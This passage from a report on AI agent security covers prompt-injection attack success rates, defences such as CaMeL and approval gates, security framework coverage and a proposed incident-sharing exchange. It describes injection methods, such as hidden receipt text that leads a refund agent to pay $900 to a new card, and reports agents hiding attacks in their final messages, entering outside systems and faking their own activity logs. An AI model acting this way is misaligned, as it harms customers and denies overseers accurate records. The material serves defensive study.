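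Sixteen attacking agents worked on each scenario in eight teams of two. They shared notes, looked at a leaderboard of the best attempts so far, and had 20 tries each, or 320 in all. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the defending model withstood the attacks when the attacking agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker.

| Defending model | Held out for 150 tries | Held out for the full budget |
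|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 1% | 1% |

The open-weight results should worry any company that runs its own model to avoid depending on a supplier. Hugging Face successfully used GLM-5.3's predecessor to read attack logs, but an agent that runs on an open-weight model and reads strangers' files needs very strict limits on what it can do.

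The attacker's ability mattered as much as the defender's. When the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the attack, Gemini 4 Argon resisted for 150 tries in all 100 scenarios, so a tester could have concluded that it was immune. The best open-weight attackers succeeded against it in about 3% of scenarios. Most criminals don't have a model like Gemini 4 Argon without its safeguards, so today's risk is closer to those lower figures. It will rise as attackers get better models.

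Google had switched off the defences outside the model for these tests, so its products should resist attacks better. In a smaller experiment with those defences on, the swarm method succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 tries, while an older automated attack succeeded in 2. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that defenders should not rely on hardening the model alone.

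### Why the number of attempts matters

A 1% success rate applies to a single attempt, and the chance of at least one success rises with each further attempt. If attempts are independent, the chance that 100 of them all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The same formula gives the other figures here.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
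|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If a model improves so that each attack attempt is a tenth as likely to succeed, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same overall chance of success. That was a serious obstacle when a person had to write every attempt. Participants in Dziemian and colleagues' contest averaged about 585 attempts each over three weeks. The Google DeepMind swarm could make up to 32,000 attempts against one model without a person writing any.

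Real attempts aren't independent, so estimates that assume they are can be too high or too low. Some situations are much easier to exploit than others. If an agent always fell for one trick in a hundred and never for the rest, repeating the same trick would gain the attacker nothing. Opus 4.5's results in a test of strong attacks show this effect. According to The Decoder, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% with ten and 99% with 100.

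Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who sees a near miss can improve on it. The swarm broke Gemini 4 Argon in 13% of scenarios within 150 tries. At a constant rate, it would have broken the model in about 26% by the 320th try, but it did so in 34%. With only 100 scenarios, some of that gap could be chance. Attackers can also reuse what works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

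The retailer can make attempts more expensive by accepting only one claim per order, so that the attacker has to buy something for each try. It could also pause an account after two suspicious receipts. But an attacker can test fake receipts privately on a similar agent and send the retailer only the ones that worked. These tests won't perfectly predict how the retailer's agent will respond, since the attacker doesn't know its instructions and tools.

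### Separating the plan from the data

Google DeepMind's CaMeL belongs to the second family of defences, which tries to limit what a successful injection can achieve. It splits the agent's work between two models and puts ordinary software in charge. A refund agent built this way might work as follows:

1. The retailer supplies a trusted request, such as "handle this refund claim under our policy". A planning model sees that request and the list of tools, but never the customer's message or the receipt. It writes a short program that looks up the order, reads the claim, works out the refund, pays it and writes to the customer.
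2. Ordinary software runs the program one line at a time.
3. When the program needs something from the receipt, the software passes the receipt to a second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools. This model returns only the values the program asked for, such as the damaged item and the amount claimed.
4. The software labels every value with its source, and the label stays attached to anything the program calculates from that value.
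5. Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with the retailer's rules. One rule might require the destination card to come from the payment company's record, and another might cap the refund at the price in the order database.

The hidden white text can still cause the quarantined model to return $900 and a new card number, but the rules reject both values. The text can't add a step to the program, because the planner wrote the whole program without reading the text. The retailer therefore no longer relies on a model detecting the attack.

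*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a company can use CaMeL with a model it can't inspect or retrain, because CaMeL adds rules around the model without changing it. The paper also finds a weakness in CaMeL's use of a restricted form of Python for its programs. The language is still flexible enough that it's hard to prove in advance where information can flow, and a stricter one would allow stronger guarantees.

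CaMeL doesn't protect an agent from false information. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes attacks on an agent's control flow, which give it a different task, from attacks on its data flow, which leave the task unchanged but supply false information. For example, a customer who sends a convincing fake photograph of damage can still get a refund from a CaMeL agent.

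False information may also be harder for models to resist than false orders. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections in documents that models were using to write compliance paperwork. Text that tried to override GPT-4o's instructions worked 30% of the time, while text that falsified the content worked every time. GPT-4o is an old model, and Claude Sonnet 5 did far better, with attacks of all types succeeding 10.7% of the time on average. But direct overrides never worked on Sonnet 5, so the attacks that succeeded were subtler.

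### Tasks the agent can no longer do

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), the paper that introduced CaMeL, reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. That is about one-twelfth fewer tasks, a loss many companies would accept in exchange for a guarantee about the agent's plan.

The loss would probably be larger in less predictable work, because CaMeL has trouble whenever the next step depends on what the agent reads. Suppose a customer attaches a letter from her bank explaining how to send money to the account that replaced her closed one. An employee would follow the letter if it looked genuine. CaMeL's planner can't do that because it can't see the letter, and the retailer wouldn't want the quarantined model to choose the agent's actions, so a person has to handle the claim. A programming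 agent faces this problem constantly, because each error message determines what it should try next.

Models that resist attacks by themselves can lose tasks too. In *INFUSE* (2026), a test of 19 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the injected instructions in only 8.4% of cases, but the share of the user's tasks that it completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when an attack was present. An attacker who can't steal anything from such an agent may still be able to stop it from working. Haiku 4.5 lost these tasks only under attack, whereas a CaMeL agent loses some even when there is no attack.

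### Keeping dangerous abilities apart

A simpler rule needs no new architecture. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison warned against giving one agent a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. An agent with only two of these is fairly safe from data theft. For example, an agent that reads private files and strangers' emails but can't send anything can't leak the files. The agent in Invariant Labs' GitHub demonstration had all three.

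The refund agent also has all three, unless the retailer limits its access to one order at a time so that it has no other customer's data to leak.

But the $900 refund needs no private data, so a rule about data theft would not cover it. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", also from 2025, is broader. It limits an agent to no more than two of the following within one session: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change something or communicate with the outside. An agent that reads customers' receipts and issues refunds would have all three, because the receipts are untrusted input, the payment service is a sensitive system, and a refund changes something. Meta would then require human approval or another reliable check.

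Rules like these are easy to explain to a manager and easy to check against a list of tools, but they exclude many of the agents people want most. An email assistant that reads the inbox and sends replies has all three abilities. A company can divide the work between two agents, but this doesn't help if the agent that reads strangers' messages can pass free text to the agent that controls the money. The first agent has to be limited to passing specific data, such as an order number and a reason chosen from a fixed list, which is much the same idea as CaMeL's.

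### Asking a person first

When a task needs a forbidden combination, the usual solution is to require human approval. This works only if the person sees what the agent is about to do.

Dziemian and colleagues' results show how often an agent's account of its actions would mislead a user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in roughly half of those its final message also met the contest's requirements, such as leaving out any sign of the attack. Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action far less often, but when it did, its final message met the requirements about 24% of the time. Most products keep a log of tool calls that would reveal the harmful action, but the logs are too long and complicated for most users to check.

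*I-HITL* (2026) found flaws in how companies deploy approval gates. It tested three attacks on ten models. Removing a spending cap and stealing credentials each worked at least once against seven of the ten, and taking over an account worked against five. None of the attacks succeeded against the Claude models. If a gate relies on the model to follow it, its protection depends on how well the model resists attack, so the retailer should put its gate in the payment software.

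Approval also takes a lot of staff time. If the retailer handles 2,000 refunds a day and a clerk needs two minutes to check each one properly, the checks take 67 hours a day, which is more than eight full-time clerks' work, and the agent saves very little. If only refunds to a new card need approval, and there are 20 of those a day, one clerk can check them properly in 40 minutes. Approval works best when it is reserved for rare actions that are hard to undo.

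### Can several layers be enough?

Many companies will answer that they don't need a guarantee. Injection succeeds less and less often, and if three independent layers each stop 90% of attacks, only one in a thousand gets through.

That calculation is weak because it assumes the filters are independent. Two filters that both judge the wording of a text tend to fail on the same texts, and Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of filters as well as single ones. Anthropic's own figures for two tests, reported by VentureBeat, show that safeguards block some attacks but not all. In a coding test, safeguards cut the success rate of single adaptive attempts against Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09%. In a test earlier in the year, where Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, attackers given 200 attempts got through 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. The same attack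 on Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed all 200 times, so the setting can matter more than the safeguard.

Layers of different kinds combine better. A receipt that fools both the model and the filter has no effect on a rule in the payment software. Acharya and Gupta compared 12 defences for agents that use MCP connectors and found that none covered more than 34% of the attack types on their list. By their count, their own four-layer combination covers 91%. That figure is theoretical because it counts the attack types a design addresses, and an attacker may still beat a defence designed for that type of attack.

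Whether layers of defense are enough depends mostly on how much one successful attack costs. If a retailer's refund agent receives 100 doctored receipts a day and 0.5% of them work, it pays a fraudulent refund every two days on average. With a $200 limit per refund, the retailer loses at most about $36,500 a year, which may well be less than it loses to people who return worn clothes. Layers are a reasonable defense for this agent, as long as the limit is enforced outside the model.

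However, the estimate assumes that attackers don't learn. If one finds a receipt that works half the time and sends it 100 times a day, the retailer loses $10,000 a day until somebody notices. So the retailer needs to cap total daily refunds as well as each refund. The reply also fails for agents that can export the customer database or deploy software, because the first successful attack may do as much damage as all later ones combined. For these agents, the retailer should use a design like CaMeL and accept that the agent will complete fewer tasks, or leave the work to people.

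### What a shared framework could require

The Decoder reports that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved, so developers could not truthfully promise to meet a framework that required agents to be immune to it. The framework could instead set several requirements that someone can check.

The first is honest measurement. The framework could require a supplier to publish how often attacks succeed after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, in each setting where it sells the agent, with and without safeguards, and to name the attacker used in the tests. The difference between Gemini 4 Argon's 100% and 66% came entirely from a stronger attacker and more attempts, and a buyer who saw only the first figure would be misled. The framework should also require new tests each time the model changes. A fixed list of test attacks would soon be useless, because developers would train on it.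 Recurring contests avoid this problem, and the organisers of the contest in Dziemian and colleagues' study already give each developer the attacks that worked on its models.

A framework could also make the safer designs easier to build. CaMeL's labels are useful only while they stay attached to the data, so a common request format would need to include the source of each value as well as spending limits. The payment company could then refuse a card number marked "from the customer's receipt".

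Each connector could carry a machine-readable label showing whether it brings in untrusted text, gives access to private data or acts on the outside world. The harness could then warn the retailer's engineers when a new connector gives the agent the last of these three dangerous abilities.

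## What the frameworks cover and what they leave out

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), written in response to NIST's request for advice on agent security, compared 16 frameworks with a list of 193 threats to systems of AI agents. Even the best framework offered direct, specific measures against only 28 of the threats.

### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

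The researchers used a generative AI model to propose threats from a technical description of agent systems that ran to thousands of pages. This produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed them, and the researchers organised the results into nine categories.

They then scored every framework on every threat. A score of 1 means minimal guidance, 2 means moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 means a direct and specific mitigation. A framework covers a threat if it scores at least 2.

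| Category | Threats | Typical problem | Best framework and its average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-tool coupling | 21 | An approval screen hides what the tools will do | OWASP, 2.00 |
| Data leakage | 34 | Private data escapes through outputs, hardware or traffic patterns | US Defense Department toolkit, 1.71 |
| Injection | 7 | An agent obeys text from outside | OWASP, the Defense Department toolkit and MITRE ATLAS, 2.14 |
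| Identity and provenance | 19 | Nobody can tell which agent acted | OWASP, 2.16 |
| Memory poisoning | 16 | An agent relies on a false note | OWASP, 2.12 |
| Non-determinism | 34 | The same input leads to different actions | Defense Department toolkit, 1.68 |
| Trust exploitation | 34 | One agent misleads another | MITRE ATLAS, 2.09 |
| Timing and monitoring | 12 | Monitoring misses an action or notices it too late | ENISA (the EU's cybersecurity agency), 1.83 |
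| Workflow architecture | 16 | An attacker corrupts a plug-in or a source the agent searches | MITRE ATLAS, 2.06 |

The paper ranks the frameworks by percentage of threats covered. The next table converts the percentages for seven of them into numbers of threats.

| Framework | Direct measures | Indirect guidance | Little or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Agentic Security Initiative | 28 | 98 | 67 |
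| Defense Department generative AI toolkit | 9 | 111 | 73 |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, by two Amazon researchers | 6 | 114 | 73 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 19 | 83 | 91 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 10 | 84 | 99 |
| US Government Accountability Office framework | 0 | 79 | 114 |
| Defense Innovation Unit guidelines | 0 | 12 | 181 |

OWASP covers 126 of the 193 threats (65.3%), but for most of those the help is indirect. Its score reflects five documents, including the Top 10 list, so a company that reads only the list gets less help. OWASP helps more with designing an agent (an average score of 2.05) than with the 109 threats that arise once the agent is running (1.64).

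Non-determinism is the worst-covered category, with an average score of 1.23 across all 16 frameworks. A framework with nothing useful on a threat still scores 1, so at most 23% of the scores in this category were above 1. The gap matters to the retailer because its agent might reject a doctored receipt one day and accept it the next, so passing a test once proves little. Data leakage is the next worst covered at 1.34, followed by trust exploitation at 1.37.

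A company that reads several frameworks will find much more guidance. Only five threats scored 1 in every framework, so the other 188 are covered at least indirectly by one or more. Three of the five concern specialised planning methods that a refund agent is unlikely to use. Another is a catch-all called "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", which no framework could be expected to address.

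### How far to trust the scores

Nguyen and colleagues did the scoring themselves, and the coverage figures depend heavily on how they distinguished "minimal" from "indirect" guidance. If a stricter reader lowered half of OWASP's indirect scores to 1, its coverage would fall from 65% to 40%.

The paper's abstract also wrongly states that no framework covers a majority of the threats in any category. OWASP's average of 2.16 on identity is possible only if OWASP covers at least 11 of the 19 identity threats. The results section says instead that no category has an average high enough to suggest meaningful coverage by most frameworks.

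A bigger problem for the retailer is that every threat counts equally. Injection, the best-documented attack on agents, accounts for seven of the 193 threats, so solving it completely would raise a framework's score by less than four percentage points. The researchers also told the AI model to look for threats that don't already affect single models. That suits a paper on groups of agents, but the retailer has only one. The list also contains plausible attacks, many of which nobody has seen in practice.

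The ranking also reflects the situation in early 2026. The Government Accountability Office published its framework in 2021, before companies used agents of this kind. The six agencies' guidance on agents came out in April 2026, the month after the study, and NIST's draft list of attacks and the ten incident practices followed in the autumn. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) also concludes that existing frameworks are inadequate for agents, though that conclusion helps support the case for the taxonomy it proposes.

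A coverage score can show that a document addresses a threat, but not that following the document would stop an attack. *Closing the Chain* (2025) uses a method better suited to testing the second. It breaks down three well-known attacks on widely used software, SolarWinds, Log4j and XZ Utils, and maps the attackers' techniques to the tasks in ten supply-chain frameworks. The same method can be applied to an attack involving a refund.

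### One fraudulent refund, step by step

Suppose a customer buys a $60 kettle, reports it broken and attaches a doctored receipt, which describes a policy of refunding $900 to a new card. The table shows how the attack moves through the retailer's systems.

| Step | Kind of framework with a requirement | Who must act | Would compliance stop the payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The receipt arrives | Threat lists name the attack; control catalogues call for filtering | Retailer | Sometimes |
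| The model accepts the false policy | Control catalogues call for training and for marking outside text | Model provider and retailer | Often, but not reliably |
| The model requests $900 | Control catalogues call for a check outside the model | Retailer | Yes, if the check covers the amount and the card |
| A clerk reviews the request | Control catalogues call for human confirmation | Retailer | Only if the clerk sees the real order |
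| The agent gets a token | Interface standards can put limits in the token | Identity service and retailer | Yes, if the limits come from the retailer's rules and the payment company enforces them |
| The payment company pays | Certification covers card data; interface standards can carry refund limits | Payment company | Certification wouldn't; a rule about the original card would |
| Logs record the refund | Control catalogues call for detailed, protected logs | Retailer and suppliers | No, but they could help stop the next one |
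| Other shops hear about it | Reporting agreements | Retailer | No |

The retailer could install a well-known filter, satisfy the first requirement in full and still let the receipt through. Making the filter stricter would risk blocking harmless messages. Siu and colleagues cite evidence of filters performing close to chance on harmless text that contains words typical of attacks. A customer who writes "please ignore my previous message" might then wait days for a refund.

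The check on the model's request is more promising. OWASP recommends a "policy enforcement point" that examines each tool call before it runs, and Google's guidance on agents also recommends fixed rules outside the model. But two retailers could both follow this advice, and satisfy an assessor who only asks whether a check exists, yet face very different losses. One retailer's rule might simply allow the refund agent to use the refund tool, so the $900 goes out, while the other's might cap each refund at the price of the order, so the attacker gets $60 at most.

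Nguyen and colleagues describe approval systems that carry out a request if nobody responds in time. This flaw in human confirmation is easy to overlook. With a two-hour limit, an attacker can submit a claim on Friday evening and have the money long before the clerk returns on Monday, even though the retailer has an approval step. Rejecting requests that time out fixes this.

Certification helps least at the step where the refund is paid. The payment-card standard, PCI DSS, aims to protect card details, and this attacker doesn't steal any, so the retailer and the payment company could both hold valid certificates and still send the $900. Paying refunds only to the original card would stop the attack, but the payment company has to apply that rule. Most AI frameworks don't cover the payment company because they are written for whoever builds or runs the agent.

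### Do frameworks reduce breaches?

There are no good figures on breaches at companies that follow agent frameworks, so the best evidence comes from ordinary IT security. The British government's Cyber Essentials scheme is a useful case because it is simple and has existed since 2014. It certifies organisations that have five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, limits on user access and protection against malware. The standard certificate relies on a verified self-assessment, while Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing.

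The UK government's preferred evidence for Cyber Essentials comes from insurance claims. According to the NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* (2024), businesses that implement the scheme are 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance. The cybersecurity minister used this figure in a speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, to argue that "we can now prove" the scheme works. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) from DSIT, the science and technology department, gives an earlier figure and explains it better. In 2022, certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same insurance policy.

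Comparing holders of the same policy removes one possible source of error, but the two groups may still differ in other ways. Certified organisations in DSIT's survey rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of ten, against 3.7 for organisations that had never held a certificate. About three quarters of the certified organisations had also taken precautions beyond the five controls, and they thought it very likely that they would have adopted the controls without the scheme. If they are right, much of the 80% is due to the kind of organisation that applies, and a careless company that obtained a certificate to win a contract should expect a smaller benefit.

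Comparisons between organisations with and without a security control can be misleading. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies, cites one in which 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Asking for a second proof of identity at login doesn't restore encrypted files, so the likely explanation is that organisations with this control are better run in general and also keep better backups.

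DSIT also cites a test in which the five controls dealt with 99% of vulnerabilities that attackers could reach from the internet. The review examines a version of this test that used four hypothetical companies and 200 randomly chosen vulnerabilities. Of the 137 that could have affected the companies, the controls fully or partly mitigated 98.5%. But the researchers assumed that companies install patches on time, and many don't. Real attackers also don't choose vulnerabilities at random.

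### Companies that add controls after an attack

Other comparisons make security look useless or even harmful, because companies often buy it after a break-in. Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*, matched 102 American organisations that suffered ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 similar ones that had reported none. They counted how many of the five functions in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework each organisation had products for. In 2018 the averages were almost the same, at 1.54 for the victims and 1.51 for the others, but by 2022 they had risen to 2.42 and 1.93. The 2022 figures alone could wrongly suggest that covering more of the framework makes a ransomware attack more likely.

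British data show a similar pattern. In the UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey*, organisations that had suffered a harmful incident were more likely to improve on all five Cyber Essentials controls afterwards. Minor incidents made no clear difference. Woods and Böhme warn in *SoK* that simple correlations in this field produce spurious results. The two main errors here are that careful companies make a framework look more effective than it is and that recent victims make it look less effective.

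The most serious attempt to get around this is Gandal, Moore and colleagues' *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, which used an Israeli survey that companies were legally required to answer. The researchers first found the usual pattern, in which companies with more precautions reported more incidents. But Israel's cyber agency had issued guidance in 2017, well before the incidents in the survey, and companies that had fully implemented it had probably strengthened their security in advance. The researchers used this to estimate the effect of the precautions themselves, with a method called instrumental variables.

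Adopting six basic precautions, including strong passwords, prompt updates and two-factor authentication, cut the estimated chance of an incident in a year from 80% to 42% for the riskiest companies. These are large companies with high revenues that sell online and use cloud services.

This is better evidence than the insurance figures, but the method relies on the strong assumption that implementing the guidance affected incidents only through the number of precautions. Companies that fully implemented it had an average of 15.8 of the 20 precautions in the survey and an incident rate of 42%, compared with 14.7 precautions and a rate of 49% for the others. About one extra precaution is a small difference to explain a gap of seven percentage points, and companies that work through 140 pages of guidance may also use their precautions better. Incidents also included failed attacks that staff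 had to deal with, and only about a tenth of the affected companies reported harm.

Together, the studies make it likely that basic controls prevent a good share of ordinary attacks. They provide much less evidence about how much protection a certificate adds.

It's also unclear how well the results will carry over to AI-assisted attacks. According to the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure*, the scheme's designers had in mind an attacker on the internet who uses publicly known tools. Those tools were scanners and ready-made exploits in 2014. They now include open-weight models, which leave companies less time to apply the same five controls, and none of those controls would stop the doctored receipt.

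### Complying without being secure

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* found that how a company implements a control matters more than whether it has one, and the two retailers with different refund rules illustrate this. Multi-factor authentication is the clearest example. In a study of Microsoft accounts, it cut the risk of compromise by 99%. But when the insurance broker Marsh compared 11 controls across whole organisations, multi-factor authentication had the weakest link to fewer insurance claims. Organisations that used it were 1.44 times less likely to claim, compared with 5.58 times for those that "hardened" their systems, for example by turning off services they didn't need.

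Marsh didn't adjust for other differences between the organisations, and its clients may face more skilled attackers. Still, uneven coverage is a plausible reason for the gap. The retailer could require a second login step for every employee and report full compliance. But its refund agent can't answer a prompt on a phone, so it might use a permanent key, which an attacker would look for.

A certificate for one standard is also weak evidence that an organisation has the controls required by another. ISO 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, is far more elaborate than Cyber Essentials, but among 53 organisations in DSIT's survey that had only the ISO certificate, 42% said they met just some of the five basic controls in Cyber Essentials. ISO 27001 mainly requires a company to assess its risks and manage them systematically, which it can do while leaving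 an old server unpatched. Gandal and colleagues cite a study of Norwegian electricity grid operators that found mixed effects of ISO certification on technical security.

The review goes too far in concluding that laws requiring specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk. The Israeli survey recorded only whether companies had each precaution, not how well they used it, and the estimated effect was still large. Some controls are also hard to implement badly. A tester can check in a few minutes whether the payment company will refund a card that didn't pay for the order, but would need much longer to judge whether the retailer "manages prompt injection risk".

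### What a framework can and cannot do

Patching shows how useful a shared vocabulary can be. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* ranks fast patching as the second most effective measure, after reducing the number of systems and services that attackers can reach. It partly credits public services that the US government funds, including a catalogue that assigns every known vulnerability a standard number and a list of those attackers are already exploiting. Only about 5% of vulnerabilities are ever exploited, so an order to patch everything within a week would waste most of the effort, whereas a small IT team can use the list to decide what to patch first.

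The same kind of service could help secure agents. If researchers find a poisoned tool description in a connector, a common name and version number would let the retailer check in minutes whether it uses that connector. Compatible logs and identities would also speed up investigations.

Minimum controls also help buyers. Almost half of the certified organisations in DSIT's survey said they spend less time checking a supplier that has Cyber Essentials. The retailer has six suppliers and no staff to inspect them, so even a modest certificate for agent software would save it work, provided the assessor tested what the software does.

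Against a flaw that nobody has found, a framework can only require companies to isolate their systems so that the flaw does less damage. Attackers do not have to follow the framework, and if it is published, they can read it and concentrate on what it omits.

A framework can't guarantee a model's behaviour either, which may be why non-determinism scored so badly. Requiring more tests makes surprises less likely, but the model can still do something unexpected with the next input. Fixed rules outside the model limit the harm from its mistakes, but they don't make it right more often.

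A voluntary framework's most basic limit is that it can't make anyone comply. Ten years after Cyber Essentials began, just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations, about 0.6%, held a certificate, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. In the Israeli survey, 384 of the 2,020 companies that responded, or 19%, said they had fully implemented the government's guidance, and about half didn't report knowing about it. Even a contractual requirement may not be enough. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (2025) starts from the problem that many businesses don't follow the payment-card standard, and compares the standard with health and data-protection laws to see whether tougher enforcement is associated with better compliance.

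Large customers have had some success in getting suppliers to meet security standards. Among organisations with Cyber Essentials certification, 35% said they first got it mainly because a government contract required it, which was the most common reason. Only 15% of certified organisations require it of their own suppliers. A government or a large bank could similarly improve agent security by refusing to buy payment software that does not enforce refund limits, and the retailer would then get the better software without negotiating for it.

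## Whether incident sharing works without legal duties

Even a large customer that tests a supplier's payment software before signing a contract can't test whether the supplier would admit to a break-in. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which members of the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed on 4 August 2026, depends on companies choosing to disclose break-ins. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat among the drafters and cites NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation as the model. That system is also voluntary, but it works largely because of the law around it.

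### What members would report

According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, SAFE's members would report cases in which an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised. They would also report certain near misses.

Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so an operator couldn't withhold a report on the grounds that everyone involved believed the target was a simulation. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure in July and found such cases, in which Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations from a misconfigured test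 environment. Those organisations needed to change their passwords whether or not the intrusions were intentional. A test of intent would also delay reports, because someone would have to establish the intent first.

The rule makes SAFE broader in one respect than October's federal practices, whose main category leaves out prompt injection. But the retailer probably wouldn't have to report the $900 refund, since its agent was allowed to use the payment service and no confidential information leaked. It would have to report an incident in which a receipt made the agent send other customers' addresses to a stranger.

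TinyFish (2026), a software vendor's newsletter, lists nine categories of evidence that members would preserve after a reportable event, including prompts, execution traces, tool calls, agent identities, permissions and human approvals. Justin Boitano of NVIDIA told Axios that the harness is the agent's "flight recorder" because it records everything the agent does. The recording is reliable only if the agent can't write to it. Mission Local reported that some of OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs in July.

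The exchange could publish tests, detection rules and machine-readable policies based on the reports. The Linux Foundation wants the exchange to have independent governance, with no single vendor or part of the industry controlling the findings. Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers". TinyFish objects that reports would still go to the alliance itself rather than to an independent party. A cloud company might hesitate to describe its worst failure to a body that its competitors help run.

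SAFE has made little progress since August. In September the Open Secure AI Alliance was still asking for comments on the draft, and its website mentioned no pilot. OpenAI and Anthropic are not members of the alliance.

### The July intrusion under SAFE's deadlines

According to Cybersecurity Dive and Axios, the draft gives members 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data, four business days to send SAFE a confidential report, 30 days to publish preliminary findings and 90 days to report on repairs. The 30-day deadline is subject to security, legal and investigative constraints, so a reluctant company could easily delay publishing.

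The table applies these deadlines to the intrusion at Hugging Face. It counts Hugging Face's deadlines from 13 July, roughly when the company detected the intruders, and OpenAI's from 20 July, when the two companies found matching evidence.

| Duty | Deadline in this case | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the affected organisation | As soon as possible after 20 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July |
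| Notify exposed customers | 16 July for Hugging Face, if it already knew of an exposure | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July but was still checking whether it affected customers' data |
| Send SAFE a confidential report | 17 July for Hugging Face, 24 July for OpenAI | Both had made public statements by then |
| Publish preliminary findings | 12 August for Hugging Face, 19 August for OpenAI | Hugging Face published its timeline on 27 July; OpenAI gave a short account on 21 July and a technical report in August |
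| Report on repairs | 11 October for Hugging Face, 18 October for OpenAI | Each company set its own schedule |

Both companies published their first accounts well before SAFE would have required them. SAFE would have mattered more for the details, because it would have set a deadline for them. When Hugging Face released its 23-page report, OpenAI added seven bullet points and promised more "in the coming weeks", according to Fortune (2026).

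SAFE might also have identified the attacker sooner. Hugging Face's confidential report, due by 17 July, could have included the OpenAI server name in its evidence. If OpenAI had been a member, the exchange could have asked it to check, which might have saved up to three days. However, the attack had already ended on 13 July.

Reporting could have helped most after Saturday 27 June, when OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity from the same test and staff let it continue. If OpenAI had treated the alert as a near miss, its report would have been due on Thursday 2 July, nine days before the agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers. Nobody could have warned Hugging Face, because nobody knew it would be the target, but an engineer who had to explain the alert in writing might have stopped the test. However, staff who saw no reason to stop the test may also have seen nothing to report.

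A reporting deadline can't start until the operator notices something. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the relevant activity on 19 July, six days after the agents' last recorded action. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a slower case, in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this about two months later, in late September, and took another week or two to tell the department, in early October.

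A deadline counted from discovery is therefore easiest to meet for a company that rarely checks its agents' logs. To close this gap, SAFE would need a second rule about how quickly members review those logs. For example, the retailer could commit to checking unusual refunds every morning and start the 72 hours from the first check that should have caught the problem.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

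In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, describes filing a report with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). He had flown through a corner of restricted airspace after another radio call drowned out part of the controller's instruction to remain clear, and he thought he had been cleared to enter. Nobody was hurt, but the same confusion could cause a collision another time.

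A pilot in his position had good reasons to report:

1. The report goes to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has that power.
2. NASA removes the pilot's identity before anyone else sees the report, and returns a slip that proves the pilot filed it.
3. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, the pilot can produce the slip. The FAA then waives the penalty, provided the violation was inadvertent and the pilot reported it within ten days.
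4. NASA publishes the lessons in a bulletin and an open database, so other pilots benefit.

The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or repeat offenders. According to TinyFish, there have been more than a million reports in total, and no reporter's identity has ever been compromised.

The waiver has value only because the FAA can otherwise impose a penalty. Filing with ASRS is voluntary, but pilots must follow the rules of the air and can lose their licence for breaking one. SAFE copies the confidential reporting but has no regulator to make that confidentiality valuable. The alliance can't take the regulator's place, because only a government can promise not to punish someone.

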